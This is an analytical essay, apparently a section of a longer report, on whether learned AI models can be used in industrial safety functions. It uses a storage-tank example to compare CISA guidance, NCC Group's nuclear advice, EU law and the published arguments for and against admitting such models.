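CISA and eight partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings, and that it can invent plausible but false data. They conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", where "safety" means functional safety, the subject of IEC 61508.

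The words "AI such as" leave some doubt about whether the sentence covers a small classifier. Elsewhere, the agencies' examples of AI in PLCs include lightweight predictive models that help maintain "a known safe state", which is close to a protective task. The guidance is therefore firm about language models but does not clearly exclude every learned model from protective tasks.

The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, citing safety and delays in the AI's response. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The advice does not ban such control, but a level controller that runs all day without approval would go against its intent unless engineers restricted the controller's authority and gave operators clear points at which to intervene.

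The agencies also want plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance falls too low, but they don't suggest any values. On the tank, the PLC could return to ordinary PID control using a separate gauge whenever the model and the gauge differ by more than five points. The plant would have to maintain the gauge and the PID settings for this fallback to work.

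The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access back in. This works much better for an adviser, whose recommendations a person can relay to the plant, than for a level controller. The controller has to send values to the PLC, so it needs either a path into the control network or a computer inside it.

The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing legal duties. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business systems, so a plant following the guidance has few detailed standards to rely on.

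### Work for the UK nuclear regulator

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has commissioned a fuller analysis from NCC Group, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). The report is consultants' advice and does not bind nuclear sites. It starts from the view that engineers are very unlikely to gain enough confidence in the learned component, so most of the safety argument must concern the system around it.

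NCC Group describes three arguments that such a case could use.

- **The plant can tolerate any output.** On the tank, an example is a setpoint that the PLC clamps between 80 and 86. Engineers have to show that every value in the range is safe, in every combination if there are several.
- **Something else prevents the accident.** This could be a monitor, a conventional trip or a person.
- **The AI removes a greater risk than it adds.** A robot that enters a radioactive area in place of a worker might qualify.

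The easiest safety argument to check is that the plant stays safe whatever the model outputs, but this doesn't justify using the model. As NCC Group points out, a random number generator held within the same limits would be equally safe. UK law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so the site would also have to show that the model is better than a conventional controller.

Where an AI's errors must be caught, NCC Group discusses monitoring its inputs, internal state and outputs. It warns against treating a model's confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations, and advises against relying heavily on detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Under this advice, DeepMind's confidence filter for data-centre cooling would not count towards a nuclear safety case, though it could stay as an extra precaution.

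The cybersecurity agencies want a return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails. NCC Group doubts that a conventional system will usually be available, because a site that had one able to do the same job would use it instead of AI. It expects most handovers to go to a person. The tank does have a conventional fallback, since PID control can hold the level and a closed inlet is safe. A robot that finds its way by camera may not have one, and a person who takes over needs time to understand the situation.

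NCC Group considers human approval of all or key decisions the most realistic arrangement for nuclear sites, but accepts that it may not suit rapid decisions. Approval also depends on people checking carefully, and the earlier section on handovers gave reasons to doubt that they will.

NCC Group also grades AI by autonomy, from information through advice and limited control to full autonomy. It recommends developing assurance methods for the lower levels before attempting full autonomy. The scale works well for the adviser and the level controller but badly for the trip, because closing one valve is a very limited action, yet failing to close it could destroy the site. NCC Group therefore considers the importance of the function separately, and expects that some highly critical functions will not be able to use AI at all, though it does not say which.

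### EU law

Two European Union laws can apply to a learned model in a plant. The AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems according to their use. The Machinery Regulation (2023) sets safety requirements for machines and applies from 20 January 2027. Under both, the requirements depend largely on whether the model is a safety component.

The AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger health, safety or property. Such a component is "high-risk", and so subject to the Act's main duties, if it helps to run critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. It is also high-risk if it belongs to a product, such as a machine or a lift, that an outside body must assess under EU product law.

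A model that trips the inlet to a town's drinking water tank is high-risk. The same model probably wouldn't be high-risk on a petrol tank like the one at Buncefield, because petrol storage is not among the listed uses. EU law on major accident hazards would still apply to the site.

The level controller is harder to classify. It meets the Act's definition of a safety component because its failure could endanger property. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. The tank needs its level controller to function, so on this reading the controller is not a safety component. An adviser usually isn't one either, unless the plant relies on its warnings for protection.

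The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, control of the training data, technical documentation and human oversight, but not a numerical failure rate. Sovrano and Masetti compared the 2021 proposal for the Act with IEC 61508 and found that the proposal assigned systems to risk categories by their use, while the standard derives an integrity level from a quantitative hazard analysis. Complying with the Act would therefore not show that the tank's trip meets SIL 2.

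Following IEC 61508 doesn't show compliance with the Act either. A maker who follows a harmonised European standard, one the EU has formally listed for the purpose, can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Sovrano and Masetti pointed out in 2022 that IEC 61508 was not harmonised. They expected it to be harmonised or replaced by 2024, probably in a form that would allow for AI, but its third edition was still in draft in 2026.

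The Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety component is narrower. It covers components, including software, that makers sell separately to perform a safety function and that the machine can work without. A plain storage tank is probably not legally a machine, but a powered mixer inside it would be. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It requires the same assessment for such systems when they are built into machines.

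This clearly covers a model that keeps learning after installation. Whether it covers a network that engineers freeze before it leaves the factory is less clear, since the network's behaviour no longer evolves. The answer matters a great deal to machine builders because most models that a cautious engineer would put in a safety function are frozen.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. A machine builder therefore has to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on learned safety components about 18 months before the AI Act's duties apply to them.

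The 2024 text of the AI Act applied its duties to machines directly and let makers combine the checks required by the Act and by machinery law in one assessment. For cars and aircraft, the Act instead leaves lawmakers to write comparable duties into the laws for those sectors. The 2026 negotiations reopened the question of which approach should apply to machines, so the 2024 text is no longer a reliable guide to which law sets the detailed duties.

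### The case for keeping learned models out of protection

In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues that every protective layer should stay deterministic, separately validated and outside the AI's authority. He holds that an AI system should never be able to change a trip setting or suppress a safety function. He accepts that AI may advise, optimise and even support control if engineers limit and monitor it.

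His main reason is that process safety assumes anyone and anything in control can be wrong. Making the model more trustworthy does not remove the need for a safeguard that works when the model fails. He also considers an attacker who moves a plant towards danger through small changes that each look reasonable. A hard-wired float switch would stop that attack on the tank.

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, reaches a similar conclusion for nuclear plants, but as a judgement about the present. He describes a learned agent that controlled the level in a chemical-industry tank where engineers could not use PID control. He suggests that such an agent might be acceptable in a nuclear plant if engineers confined its inputs and outputs, tested it and kept conventional safety systems behind it. But he thinks the field does not seem ready for AI in emergency shutdown, where the nuclear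 industry has been wary even of ordinary digital equipment. He contrasts a model that is right 94% of the time with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear control requires.

The case is convincing for the tank, where a cheap float switch is enough and engineers know how it fails. The switch qualifies because of the evidence about its failures. Determinism is a poor test, because a frozen neural network would pass it too.

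Keeping models out of protective functions also does not settle the borderline cases. The level controller is outside the protective functions but still determines how often the trip has to work. The adviser can weaken an operator response that the safety calculation counts as a layer of protection. A total ban on probabilistic models would exclude neural networks, but also any smart transmitter that contains a state filter.

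The hardest cases are hazards that no simple instrument can detect. A float switch can detect a high level in a tank, but no comparable device can recognise a pedestrian about to step into the road. Excluding learned models therefore gives up much less in a tank farm than in a driverless car, which would have to operate without that protection or not operate at all.

### The case for admitting them on conditions

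A more permissive rule would let a learned model add a trip but never block one. On the tank, the float switch and the model could each control a contact in the circuit that holds the inlet valve open, so that either could close the valve regardless of the other. The safety calculation would count only the float switch, so a model that missed a high level would not invalidate it.

Bye discusses a similar proposal by R. Winther about whether AI can be used safely even if the AI itself is not safe. It may be possible if the safety claim rests on conventional systems. An AI model used this way could arguably count as usage level C in TR 5469, because the plant's claimed protection does not depend on it. Koelemij's rule would still exclude the model from the protective layer, even though the model could not suppress a trip.

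By the earlier figures, the tank without an operator would overflow 0.001 times a year. If all the trip's failures are in the float switch, adding a model that independently detects 95% of high levels would cut this to 0.00005. However, the added model can do harm by tripping too often.

But suppose the model also causes a false trip every week, and each restart has a small chance of ending in an overflow because operators refill the tank by hand. If that chance is one in 100,000, the restarts add 0.00052 overflows a year, and the model still makes the tank safer. If it is one in 10,000, they add 0.0052, and the tank overflows five times as often as it would without the model. Bypassing the circuit to stop the false trips could also disable the float switch.

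The rule therefore works where stopping is safe and restarting is routine. It doesn't cover cases where a trip is dangerous. For example, if the tank supplied cooling water to a reactor, a model that could close the inlet could cause an accident. The rule also doesn't help with detecting a pedestrian in the road, because there is no conventional detector on which to base the safety claim.

Those cases need a rule based on evidence, which would allow a learned model to perform any protective function if it were shown to have the required integrity. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 takes this approach for class II technology. Bye likewise argues that the safety requirements should stay the same whatever technology the system uses. This is the most consistent position, since a neural network and a float switch would have to meet the same standard.

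It is also the hardest to put into practice, because a tank's trip may never meet enough real demands to supply the evidence. Engineers cannot yet apply the rule to class III technology because they do not yet know what evidence would be sufficient.
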